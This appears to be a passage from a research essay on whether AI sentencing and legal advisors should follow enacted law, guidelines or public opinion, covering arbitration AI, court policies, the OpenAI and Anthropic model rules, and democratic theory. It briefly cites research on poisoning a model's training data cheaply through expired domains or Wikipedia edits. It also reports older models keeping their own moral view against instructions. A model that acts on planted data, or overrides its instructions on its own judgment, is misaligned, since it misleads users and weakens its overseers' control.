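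Personas are supposed to restore the variety, and Arbel found that they moved six of the eight models closer to lay people's judgments about the hidden fee. But Arbel also cites research in which a model playing a member of a demographic group sometimes sounded more like an outsider imitating the group than like its members. If asked how Black Americans view a police stop, for example, the model might give other people's stereotype of their views.

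Some critics reject the idea altogether. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a discussion in which one speaker argued that models "do not pass an ordinary reader test" because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. She also cited research by Google computer scientists showing that someone could plant a false idea in a model's training data for as little as $60, by buying expired web domains or editing obscure Wikipedia entries. Poll samples can also be biased, but they aren't open to this kind of tampering.

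The charge of randomness has some support. Posner and Saran cite a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models answered up to half of a set of legal disputes inconsistently, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Developers can reduce this problem by running the model many times and reporting the spread of answers. Bias is harder to correct because repeating the question only makes the biased answer look more certain.

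The case for simulated opinion is even weaker for punishment. None of Arbel's three experiments asked for a prison term, and Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at measuring how much it matters. The disagreement over sentencing is largely about how much to punish. A model would also miss a shift in opinion like the one in New South Wales if it happened after the training data ended. Simulated answers could help a researcher draft a questionnaire or choose which facts to vary before putting the questions to people.

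### Why the results differ

Differences in the task explain much of the pattern. Posner and Saran's models received statutes, precedents and briefs and had to reach a legal decision, which encourages legal reasoning. Arbel's models received a short story without any law and had to say how careless or how fair something was. The same model may therefore follow one standard when it advises on a case and is given the robbery guideline, and another when a member of the public asks it what a robber deserves.

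The role assigned in the prompt also affects a model's answers, though less predictably. Telling GPT-4o that it was a scholar rather than a judge made it follow precedent more closely. In Arbel's negligence experiment, personas cut the models' average error on the cost of a precaution from 5.6 points to 3.3, but raised their error on common practice from 3.5 to 4.7. A developer who used a persona to make a model sound more like the public would have to test it on each kind of question.

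Models differ from one another as much as people do. In the accident case, their scores ranged from 50% to 100%. Every model named in these experiments has since been replaced, and the results on steering and the punishment games depend most on old models. The steering results come mainly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and in the punishment games the two reasoning models already took more account of cost than the other two. The finding that models follow legal rules more closely than judges do is more likely to hold for future models, since it appeared in two unrelated cases and was strongest in the newest models tested.

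The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion about a model. In the accident case, GPT-5 looks perfect compared with the experimenters' reading of the law, but strange compared with what federal judges do. A model can also be closer to students than to judges, or closer to lay people than to lawyers, and still be far from both groups.

Anyone building an advisor for cases like the hammer robbery would learn more from testing the finished system, with its instructions and the guideline attached. They could change one fact at a time, such as the remorse, the previous convictions or the assistant's injuries. They could then compare each change in the recommended sentence with what the guideline requires and with what a lay panel would choose after reading the same file. They would need to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

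## What courts, arbitration bodies and AI developers tell their systems to follow

Organisations that deploy AI legal advisors have said more about who makes the final decision than about which standard the advice should follow. Courts mostly insist that a judge decides, and AI companies leave much of the choice of standard to whoever writes the instructions. One American arbitration body has trained a system on its own past awards.

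### An arbitrator trained on past awards

The American Arbitration Association administers private arbitrations. In November 2025, it and its international division announced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both sides must agree to use it. Otherwise, the case goes to a human arbitrator as usual.

The parties upload their claims and evidence, and each party checks the system's summary of them for accuracy. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and signs. According to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. Specialists then refined it with labelled examples, and construction lawyers and arbitrators commented on successive versions.

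The system is therefore meant to follow the reasoning of past arbitrators. AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a fact sheet, promotes this as an advantage over "generic legal text". Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra work on a house. The contract requires the owner's written approval for any extras, and the builder never got it, but the owner watched the work and did not object. American courts sometimes treat such conduct as giving up the requirement, so the case could go either way. A model given only the contract might simply apply the clause. A model trained on awards would have learned how arbitrators usually weigh the clause against the owner's conduct, which the builder would want to know before deciding whether to bring the claim.

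Past arbitration awards are a riskier guide to what the law requires than court judgments are. Courts seldom review the merits of an award, so an arbitrator's legal mistake usually stands and can enter the training data unmarked. Training data made up of court judgments would at least include some appeal decisions that correct lower courts' errors. The specialists who labelled examples may have caught some of the mistakes, but they could also have shared the habits of the arbitrators they were checking.

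The parties never see the draft award. They can correct a misstatement of their claim, but they cannot object to the reasoning until the award is final, so only the human arbitrator can catch a bad argument before then. According to the fact sheet, the arbitrator is responsible for any deficiencies. The fact sheet reports savings of time and money but not how often arbitrators change the draft, which would be more informative about the quality of the review. A low rate of changes would still be ambiguous, because it could mean that the drafts are excellent or that arbitrators sign whatever they receive.

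The published figures on speed differ. Early testing showed cases finishing 20% to 25% faster and costing at least 35% less. According to Akin Gump, AAA-ICDR also projected that a case that normally takes 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a reduction of about 40% to 50%. Both speed figures come from AAA-ICDR, which sells the service, and the larger one is a forecast.

In February 2026, the service covered only low-value construction cases without live witnesses or complicated issues. The fact sheet's answer on whether the system suits complex or subjective cases is "Not yet". AAA-ICDR planned to extend it that year to other industries and larger claims, and later to disputes with several parties or across borders. Akin Gump said it would publish another briefing once there was more reliable data on how people rate the awards. Because the system works only from documents, it avoids questions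 like whether the man's remorse in the hammer robbery seemed real, which the judge had to weigh in sentencing him.

The human signature also has a legal purpose. Most countries enforce foreign awards under the New York Convention, a treaty that covers awards "made by arbitrators". A losing party might argue that a machine made the award, or that enforcing it would violate public policy. Akin Gump thinks that human review reduces the risk of the first argument without removing it, and that the parties' consent makes it harder to claim that the tribunal exceeded its powers. Consent also gives legitimacy to the standard the system follows, because two companies can agree to have their dispute decided as arbitrators have decided similar ones. Criminal courts cannot rely on consent in this way, because defendants do not choose the standard for their sentences.

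### What courts and legislators require

South Korea has gone further than most countries in planning to use AI in criminal sentencing. Sungsoo Choi and Oh (2026) report that its Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025, to be carried out in stages. Its declared tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. "Improving the sentencing system" could mean building a search engine for similar cases or a model that recommends sentence lengths. It is also unclear whether improvement would mean closer agreement with guidelines, past sentences or public opinion.

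Choi and Oh reviewed Korean research on *legal judgment prediction*, in which a model learns to forecast a court's decision from a description of the case. They found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. No study had both an engineer and a jurist among its authors, and none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model. Engineers had therefore been choosing what the models would predict, and Choi and Oh argue that this choice has legal consequences.

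They propose splitting the prediction into three stages: whether the defendant is guilty, which provision applies, and what the sentence should be. This could matter in the hammer robbery if the only evidence against the man was a blurred video. A model trained to predict the number of months directly from the case file might learn that weak evidence goes with fewer months on average, because some of those defendants were acquitted, and recommend eighteen months. That would be wrong, because a court that is unsure of his guilt should not sentence him, and a court that finds him guilty should not shorten his sentence because the video was doubtful.

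Choi and Oh also want designers to build in constitutional requirements from the start, including judicial independence, the duty to give reasons and the culpability principle, which ties punishment to the offender's guilt. Before any court uses a model, they would require controlled access to data and simple models whose workings people can inspect. One technique they suggest, SHAP, divides a prediction among the facts that produced it. For the man with the hammer, it might show (in invented numbers) that the weapon added 14 months, his clean record took off 8 and the town where the trial took place added 3. A judge would see from the last figure that the model had learned a local habit with no basis in law. The first two figures would show only how the model reached its answer, and the judge would still need the guideline to know whether 14 months is the right addition for a hammer.

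Other court systems have focused on keeping AI out of the decision. The English judiciary's guidance of October 2025 recommends against using AI for legal research or legal analysis, and makes judges personally responsible for what they issue in their own name. The American federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating core functions to AI, including deciding cases. In India, the High Court of Kerala barred the state's district judges in July 2025 from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. A model that recommended four years for the robber would clearly violate the Kerala policy. Under the American guidance, the same recommendation might be acceptable if the judge worked through the case independently but not if she copied the number, and an observer could find it hard to tell which she had done.

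These rules do not need to cover the choice between public opinion and the law, because the judges who must follow them are already bound by the law. That choice matters in practice once a court allows a tool to recommend a sentence, because somebody then has to decide what to train it on.

The European Union's AI Act allows such tools but regulates them. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps a judicial authority research the facts and the law or apply the law to a particular case, and AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". An AI arbitrator used in Europe could therefore be high-risk too. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on training data quality, transparency, accuracy and risk management. Organisations that use them must arrange human oversight, keep logs and report serious incidents. These duties were originally due to apply from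 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Because the Act refers to "applying the law", developers cannot use an opinion poll to judge whether a system's advice meets the accuracy requirement, at least if the system is sold to help judges with the law. The wording does not settle whether they should compare the advice with the text of the guideline or with the sentences that courts have passed.

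### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

A court or law firm that builds an advisor on a general-purpose model also takes on the developer's rules for that model. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 version, lists five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover while staying under human oversight.

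When instructions conflict, the model follows a *chain of command*. OpenAI (2025) set out its levels in the previous version of the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version line by line with the current one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The table applies the hierarchy to an advisor for English judges, using invented developer and user instructions.

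| Level, from highest to lowest | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | Do not violate laws |
| System | OpenAI | Special rules for younger users |
| Developer | The court or company that builds the advisor | Apply the Sentencing Council's robbery guideline |
| User | The judge | Also show the sentence if the harm is category 3 |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing |

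A court that builds its own tool can therefore set the standard as its developer, and a judge using the tool could not change that standard by asking it to follow the polls. In an ordinary chat, where no developer has given instructions on sentencing, the user's request determines the standard. The AI should estimate public opinion if the user asks what sentence most people would give the robber, and give the guideline if the user asks what it prescribes.

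Documents in the conversation have no authority of their own. If the case file contains a letter in which the shop assistant demands a ten-year sentence, the model should treat the letter as evidence of how the crime affected her, not as an order. The model also needs an instruction to apply a guideline that a judge pastes in without comment, though it could reasonably infer one.

The root-level rules about law are narrow. Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts more emphasis on preventing the model from "violating applicable laws", which limits the model's own conduct and the help it gives to lawbreakers. A model that recommends seven years for a robbery when the guideline suggests four breaks no law, so it could obey the rule and still give a judge advice that no English court should follow.

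Other parts of the Spec are more relevant to the question. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. For a model that advises a judge, the professional norm is presumably to apply the guideline. For a newspaper reader who asks whether three years was a fair sentence, a social norm could be closer to what the neighbours think. This description covers both norms but doesn't specify which to follow when they conflict.

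The Spec also tells models to approach questions objectively unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A defence lawyer can ask for the best argument for a suspended sentence, but the model should not assume that a user who sounds angry wants a long sentence. This should reduce flattery. It is less helpful on the amount of punishment, because the guideline's figure, the courts' average and the median poll answer for the hammer robbery are all objective facts, yet they differ by years.

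OpenAI does not want models to settle such matters alone. It argues in *our approach to the model spec* that if it trained models to obey only the instructions that served its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Spec extends the point to predictions about what people would want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model undermines human agency if it decides for itself what a person truly wants or which choices society should make. So a model asked to apply the guideline could mention that many people would find four years too short, but should not quietly add a year to satisfy them.

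This approach works only if somebody names a standard. If a user just asks "What should he get?", the model has to infer what kind of answer they want. A judge probably wants the guideline, the robber's sister probably wants a forecast, and the shop assistant may want an opinion about justice. When the conversation does not reveal who is asking, the answer will depend on the mix of law and popular opinion the model absorbed in training. A model could avoid that by giving the guideline's answer, saying that it comes from the guideline, and offering a forecast or an opinion about justice as well.

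Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new version because many of its examples have obvious answers, which do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A sentencing request in which the guideline and the public disagree would be a good harder example. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is testing new training methods and has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Older OpenAI models sometimes kept to their own moral view when researchers instructed them otherwise, so a court should test whether the model follows instructions before relying on the chain of command.

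Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would in its position, to give weight to the rule of law among many other values, and to be even-handed by default on contested political questions. The comparison with a professional helps when Claude is advising a judge, because a conscientious court clerk would start from the guideline whatever she thought of it. It helps less when a member of the public asks, because a criminologist, a victims' advocate and a defence barrister could all be conscientious and still recommend different sentences.

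The two companies' documents would probably lead to similar advice in a court's own tool, where the instructions name the guideline. The advice could differ more when a guideline's result seems plainly unjust, such as a long mandatory term for a trivial part in a crime. A model trained mainly to follow rules might only state the term, while one trained to exercise a professional's conscience might add that the judge should look for a lawful exception. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same case.

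### Whether people act on the advice

People can already get legal advice from a chatbot, and in experiments they are at least as willing to act on it as on a lawyer's. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed people in the United Kingdom answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real questions from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o and a lawyer who specialised in the field had each answered every question. Each participant saw nine answers from ChatGPT-4o and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

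| Group | ChatGPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 50 people not told the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, 50 people told the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, 78 people not told the source | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source preferred the model's advice in both experiments. Among those who did know, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Labelling the advice as AI-written evidently did not put people off. In a third experiment, 110 other people could tell the model's advice from the lawyers' at a rate above chance, so the preference in the first two may partly reflect a recognisable style. The lawyers were unpaid and had been asked to be brief, so their advice may not have been their best.

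Some of the answers show why this confidence could be misplaced. One person asked about a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated that name as if it were a real statute, but the lawyer worked out that the person probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Another person wanted to build a metal fence, but the council had insisted on plain timber. The model advised complying with the council, while the lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area.

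The fence answer resembles the mistake lay people make when they treat official-looking small print as final and never ask whether the law supports it. The model did not always make that mistake. When a landlord relied on a "no pets" clause after promising that a dog was fine, the model's answer was that the promise might count, while the lawyer warned that this would be a hard argument to win. The study measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether the advice was right, so it cannot show how often people would have gone wrong. In an earlier survey cited by Schneiders and colleagues, 45% of people said they would be likely to use a language model for legal advice in future, but the share ranged from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law. The study asked about everyday problems, and neither it nor the survey asked about prison sentences.

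People affected by a decision seem more wary. A press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes research at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

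These effects are large, but they raised confidence only to about the middle of the scale, and people who got an explanation were still more inclined to appeal than not. Nobody in the three groups imagined a judge working alone, so the results do not show how much of the distrust was due to AI and how much to losing. The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected by the court. That fits Tom Tyler's view that people obey the law because they see its procedures as fair, and it suggests that people might tolerate an unpopular standard if the court explained it properly.

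An explanation can also discourage appeals that should be made. If a model misread the robbery guideline and recommended six years, a polite account of how it reached that figure might persuade the man not to challenge it. The most useful explanation would let his lawyer check each step of the calculation. A general description of how the AI was trained could raise trust without making the mistake easier to find.

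What people are willing to do in an experiment is also a poor guide to what professionals do at work. In a 2026 field study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, public defenders, whom American states provide for defendants who cannot pay for a lawyer, ignored a tool that predicted sentences. Defenders who appear before the same few judges every week may feel that they already know what those judges will do, and they may want other kinds of help. In Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, an American task force on AI in criminal justice lists research, document review, drafting motions and preparing cases as tasks for which overworked public defenders might use general-purpose models. A model used for these tasks could still influence a sentence, because the precedents it finds and the mitigating facts it puts first in a draft will affect what the judge hears.

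## Democratic arguments for public judgment and for enacted law

Suppose an AI advisor recommends four years for the hammer robber because the guideline gives four, but in a careful survey most people who read his file would choose six. Either sentence could be defended as the people's choice. Voters elect the Parliament that created the body that writes the guideline, but they answered the survey directly. Legal scholars and philosophers argued about this kind of conflict long before anyone proposed an AI advisor, and their arguments apply to what developers train a model to follow.

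### The argument that law must match public judgment

The American legal scholar Joshua Kleinfeld thinks that law should reflect the "ethical life" of the community it governs, meaning the values that appear in its public debates or that its customs and institutions imply. In *Three Principles of Democratic Criminal Justice*, Kleinfeld (2017) connects this idea to reconstructivism, a theory of punishment. Koh (2024) summarises the theory as the view that criminal law rebuilds the moral basis of a social order after somebody has attacked it.

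Robinson and Wilt adopt Kleinfeld's view of democracy and add evidence from psychology. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a democracy, citizens must be able to see themselves as the authors of the law. Kleinfeld calls this the "authorial ideal", and elections alone do not satisfy it.
2. Citizens can see themselves as authors only if the law reflects their own judgments.
3. On crime, unlike most subjects, ordinary people have detailed judgments and largely share them.
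4. A criminal law that contradicts those judgments therefore lacks democratic standing.

The second step is open to doubt. A tennis club member who loses a vote on fees can still regard the new fees as the club's own decision, because she accepts the vote. A defender of the argument could answer that national elections are much cruder, because somebody who chooses a party for its tax policy also gets its sentencing policy, which they may never have heard of.

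The third step is true of how people rank crimes, but not of how much punishment they would give. When Robinson and Kurzban's participants ranked crimes in person, their agreement reached 0.95 out of 1. The argument is therefore strong against a law that punishes a lookout as severely as a killer, but weak against a guideline that gives four years when the average person would give five.

Kleinfeld's argument also requires the judgments of real people. He criticises political theorists who work out what citizens would agree on after an ideal discussion and then treat that imagined agreement as the people's will. Robinson and Wilt report that he calls this "a mistake of the first order". A developer who asks a language model to predict what an informed public would decide does something very similar.

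### Laws that are harsher than the public

Robinson and Wilt argue that American criminal law often fails the authorial ideal, usually by being too harsh. The table gives three of their examples.

| Law | What it does | What people chose in studies |
|---|---|---|
| Three strikes | Requires a very long term, often life, for a third felony | In Ohio, 88.4% supported such a law, but only 16.9% gave life to an offender it would have covered |
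| Felony murder | Treats a death during a felony as murder, even if it was an accident, and applies to accomplices too | About the penalty for manslaughter, and less for the accomplice |
| Adult trials of juveniles | Lets courts try and sentence some children as adults | For setting a sleeping companion on fire, an average of 5.4 years at age 14 and 11 months at age 10 |

They trace such laws to four causes. The first is that legislators misjudge what voters want. California passed its three strikes law in 1994, an election year, after two notorious murders. One state senator said of the bills, "I'm going to vote for these turkeys because my constituents want me to." Legislators also hear from a narrow group. Robinson and Wilt cite Lisa Miller's research on congressional crime hearings between 1947 and 1998, which found that criminal justice officials dominated the witness lists and community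 groups were almost absent.

Pressure from interest groups is the second cause. In Pennsylvania, copying a CD illegally can bring up to five years in prison, though only 12% of Americans think it should be punishable with prison at all. North Carolina has a separate offence for taking milk crates, with up to 30 days in jail the first time, even though its ordinary theft law already covers them. Robinson and Wilt mostly infer the lobbying from who benefits, so this evidence is weaker than the senator's remark.

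Third, legislatures sometimes put deterrence ahead of desert. When New Jersey rewrote its criminal code in the 1970s, the first draft recommended abandoning the felony murder rule. The final version kept it, with a narrow defence for some accomplices, on the theory that robbers who risk a murder conviction will commit fewer robberies.

Finally, legislatures write very broad offences and rely on prosecutors and judges to apply them sensibly. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy any "tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation. Prosecutors used it against John Yates, a fisherman who had thrown three undersized fish back into the sea. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, but four of the nine justices would have upheld it. In Pennsylvania, a single offence with a ten-year maximum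 covers both chaining a 14-year-old to a wall for a month and locking a 17-year-old in her room for half an hour. State residents put the first in a grade with a 20-year maximum and the second in a grade with a one-year maximum.

The law can also be more lenient than the public. In 2016, Vermont passed a law allowing offenders up to the age of 20 to be tried as juveniles, but most American adults in one study put the minimum age for an adult trial at about 16.

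California's three strikes law is a harder case for Robinson and Wilt than they allow. Eight months after the legislature passed it, voters approved essentially the same law in a ballot initiative, by about 72% to 28%, so the legislators had correctly predicted how people would vote. The Ohio survey suggests that many of those voters would not have given a life sentence to the offenders the law covered, but the vote and the survey responses were both genuine public judgments. Someone has to decide which of them the law should follow, and the authorial ideal provides no way to decide. In 2012, after the law had been in force for 18 years, Californians voted to restrict the life terms mainly to people whose third crime was serious or violent, so the initiative process eventually brought the rule closer to what people choose in individual cases.

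### The argument for following enacted law

On the opposing view, a people makes its decisions by electing legislators who pass laws. *Justifiably Punishing the Justified*, a law review article, says that majorities govern themselves by having an elected legislature set policy and judges and officials apply it. J. Harvie Wilkinson, a federal appeal judge, writes in *In Defense of American Criminal Justice* (2014) that the system's democratic virtues include legislation, the jury and accountable state judges.

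A legislature has two advantages over a survey for deciding how severe sentences should be. Every adult citizen can vote for it and later vote it out, and it has to pay for its choices. A survey respondent who favors a ten-year sentence does not have to find the money for the prison place or take it from hospitals. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to AI. It proposes using law as a source of rules for AI systems because, ideally, law comes from transparent processes that answer to the public. It treats compliance with law as a minimum that other methods can add to.

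Equal treatment is another reason to follow enacted law. Two men might commit identical robberies, and a judge might sentence one on Monday and the other on Friday. If a robber in another city killed a shopkeeper on Wednesday, a model that followed the latest polls might recommend an extra year for the second man because of a crime he had nothing to do with. A published rule gives both men the same starting point, lets their lawyers advise them and gives an appeal court a standard for checking the sentences.

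Defendants also need protection from majorities, because they are few and usually unpopular, and in Britain most convicted prisoners cannot vote. But this need supports constitutional rights and independent courts more than it supports legislation. In Robinson and Wilt's examples, the defendants needed protection from the legislature, and the public would have treated them better.

Taking policy directly from majorities also poses a logical problem. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government* (2001), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit shows that people who are each consistent can produce contradictory majorities when they vote on one question at a time. The table adapts his example to the hammer robbery.

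| | Is this man dangerous? | Should dangerous robbers get more than four years? | Should this man get more than four years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that had learned the majority answer to each question would give the judge contradictory advice: that the man is dangerous, that dangerous robbers should get more than four years, and that this man should not. A developer could avoid the contradiction by asking people only what the sentence should be. But the judge has to give reasons, and no consistent set of reasons would have majority support. Pettit points out that a small body such as a committee can notice the contradiction and reconsider, while a whole electorate cannot. Legislatures can reconsider too, though the milk crate laws suggest that they do not always do so.

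### Taking sentencing policy away from politicians

Pettit thinks ordinary electoral politics handles punishment badly. *Is Criminal Justice Politically Feasible?* (Pettit 2002) describes an "outrage dynamic" in which the exposure of some evil provokes public outrage, which forces politicians to react. However well a lenient system works, some offender who avoided prison will eventually commit a terrible crime. An opposition politician can then win votes by blaming the system, even if crime has fallen overall. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004) gives the example of Michael Dukakis, a presidential candidate in 1988. His state, Massachusetts, had relatively light sentences and a good record on crime. His opponent, George Bush, drew attention to Willie Horton, a prisoner who had committed a horrific crime while on temporary release, and Dukakis never shook off the charge of being soft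 on crime.

Pettit proposes a penal policy board as the solution. Parliament would appoint it to represent the relevant experts, bodies of opinion and the people as a whole. The board would write sentencing guidelines, monitor their effects and weigh the total benefits and drawbacks of any change. Parliament could still overrule or abolish the board but would not make its daily decisions, as many countries leave interest rates to a central bank and electoral boundaries to a commission.

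According to Pettit, whether such a board is democratic depends on the purpose of democracy. If the purpose is to carry out the people's collective will, moving power to an appointed board weakens democracy. Pettit prefers the view that its purpose is to ensure that government acts only on reasons that everybody accepts as relevant in public debate, such as safety, cost and fair treatment. A board that has to defend its guidelines with such reasons may do this better than a minister who fears bad press. Robinson and Wilt reply that the board would be a miniature society in which experts predominate and the public cannot take part, so its conclusions would be those of the experts rather than the people.

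The British legal scholar Nicola Lacey has proposed something similar, modelled on the committee that sets interest rates at the Bank of England. Bennett (2016), in *Why Greater Public Participation in Criminal Justice?*, reports that the political theorist Albert Dzur doubts that politicians would have the will to create such a committee, or that the public would support it for long after having no part in its work. Dzur also argues that many of its decisions would be political rather than technical. The comparison with interest rates is weak on this point, because a central bank has an inflation target and can find out two years later whether it was hit, while a criminal sentence has no such test. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that good results are not enough even for central banks, because every institution sometimes fails and then needs another reason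 for people to accept it.

The criminologist Franklin Zimring reached a similar conclusion from the history of American punishment. He and his colleagues studied California's three strikes law and argued that hostility to criminals is common to all democracies, but that democracies differ in how many institutions, such as parole boards and sentencing judges, stand between that hostility and the time an offender serves. California's law removed several of these institutions at once. Lacey (2013) describes a group of scholars who think there is too much democracy in America, where voters elect many of the officials who carry out criminal policy as well as those who make it. Robinson and Wilt consider Zimring's position more radical than Pettit's because, as they read it, bureaucratic elites would replace popular influence entirely.

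One reply is that elections can also reduce punishment. Goldstein, in a Yale Law Journal book review, points to recent local elections and grassroots campaigns as evidence that reformers can win votes, and finds that younger Americans are less punitive than older ones. If opinion keeps softening, an insulated board could preserve harsh sentences that a more lenient public would reduce. But this reply depends on the trend continuing, and American opinion on crime hardened again between 2020 and 2023. Zimring's argument applies whichever way opinion moves, because it is meant to stop sentences from following every swing.

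### Doubts about lay participation

Dzur and Kleinfeld want ordinary people to have a larger part in criminal justice. In *Manifesto of Democratic Criminal Justice*, Kleinfeld (2017) divides reformers into two camps. One blames a vengeful or badly informed public for the state of American justice and trusts officials and experts to repair it. The other blames bureaucracies that have lost touch with the public's sense of justice. Dzur belongs to the second camp and thinks the public seems punitive because politicians mobilise people with slogans and never ask them to work through a decision together.

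Rappaport (2020), in *Some Doubts About "Democratizing" Criminal Justice*, questions the second camp's assumptions. He points out that it is often unclear who belongs to a local "community" or whether its members want the same thing. In the hammer robbery, the community could be the shop's customers, the robber's neighbours or the whole city. Rappaport also thinks that much social science contradicts the claim that lay people are mostly lenient. Finally, he asks what the reformers, who want both less punishment and more participation, would do if participation produced more punishment.

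The studies comparing lay people and judges only partly support Rappaport's second doubt, because lay leniency varied with the crime and the method. Even so, that variation makes lay leniency a poor basis for a reform programme.

Some reformers have an answer to the third doubt. *By Any Means*, an essay on changing how criminal law is made, discusses the legal scholar Jocelyn Simonson, who wants to shift power towards the poor and minority groups whom the system punishes most, mainly to reduce their domination by others. She accepts that this could lead to either more punishment or less. Her position is consistent, but it means she can't promise that participation will reduce imprisonment. Developers who favour public judgment must also decide whether to accept harsher results. If they would discard a lay panel's answers whenever these were harsher than the guideline, they are training the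 model to be lenient and should say so.

### Whether a poll gives anyone authority

A poll can show what people think without giving anybody the right to act on it. Bennett discusses the idea that a democracy can delegate decisions much as a person consents. Taking somebody's car is theft, for example, unless the owner has lent it. Similarly, the public can authorise a sentencing body through its elected parliament. Nobody has authorised survey respondents, who were chosen by a polling firm and agreed to give an opinion. A developer's paid raters have even less standing, since the company hires them, writes their instructions and can replace them if it dislikes their answers.

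A random sample at least resembles the public. But the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting even a well-informed random panel decide for everybody else, because the rest of the population would have to defer to conclusions it had not reached. By the authorial ideal, too, citizens cannot easily see what 300 strangers decided as their own work. One commenter on *Lafont* (2020), a discussion of her work on the blog Equality by Lot, answers that people would trust such a panel if the outcome were demonstrably the same whichever citizens were drawn. Developers could test for this consistency by putting the same cases to several panels. The simulated juries in the research on punitive damages would do well on this test when deciding how severely to punish, but badly when setting dollar awards.

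Even the advocates of public judgment do not want it to decide individual cases. Robinson and Wilt imagine an online poll that sets a particular offender's sentence, and say they know of no writer who supports this. Their own reforms apply to legislatures. Before passing a criminal law, legislators would have to find out through controlled studies whether it conflicts with the community's judgment. If it does, they would have to explain publicly why they are passing it anyway. A permanent commission would order the studies and monitor compliance. An AI advisor that told a judge to ignore the robbery guideline because a lay panel preferred six years would go well beyond this proposal.

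### Laws passed by mistake or under pressure

Even if Robinson and Wilt are right and a legislature passed a harsh law only because it misread the public, the law still binds judges, because its validity depends on how the legislature passed it and not on why members voted for it. Any other rule would be unworkable. Robinson and Wilt say that most laws have several causes and that they do not fully account for any of them. If a court could disregard a statute whenever a study found that the legislature had misread the public, its decision might depend on whether the researchers had asked about three strikes laws in general or about one offender.

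A binding law can still be a bad one. Bowers and Robinson distinguish the legitimacy a system earns through fair procedures from the moral credibility it earns through just results. The milk crate law may have legitimacy but lack moral credibility. Judges have several lawful ways to narrow that gap. In countries that allow it, they can strike down a statute that violates the constitution. They can also read an unclear statute narrowly, as the Supreme Court did for Yates, or choose the lower end where the law leaves a range of penalties. An AI advisor could point out these options and tell the judge that a penalty seems far out of line with public judgment, but it should not change its statement of what the law requires.

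Sentencing guidelines have a slightly weaker democratic claim than statutes because voters do not elect the people who write them. In England, the guidelines get their authority from a statute that ordinarily requires courts to follow them.

### Whether platform rules deserve the same respect

The democratic argument for enacted law mostly fails for the rules of an online platform. Nobody elects Meta's managers, and the company writes the rules, enforces them and hears most of the appeals. Kolt and colleagues similarly complain that the policies AI companies write for their own models get too little public input and scrutiny.

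Users agree to the rules when they join, but few read them, and someone whose friends or customers are all on one platform cannot easily leave. Facebook once let users vote on changes to some of its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and 88% of them opposed the company's plans. Facebook still abolished the voting system, one of the changes they had voted against.

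Other reasons for following written rules do apply to platforms. Users can adjust their behaviour to a published rule, and two people who post the same threat should get the same penalty. An AI advisor for moderators therefore has good reason to start from the platform's policy. It has less reason to defer to that policy when it is unclear, contradicts itself or conflicts with the law or human rights standards. Public judgment also has a stronger claim here than in court, because it would not override a decision by voters or their representatives. A forum whose members write and vote on their own rules is closer to a small democracy, and its rules deserve more deference than a company's.

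### Where the law itself asks the community

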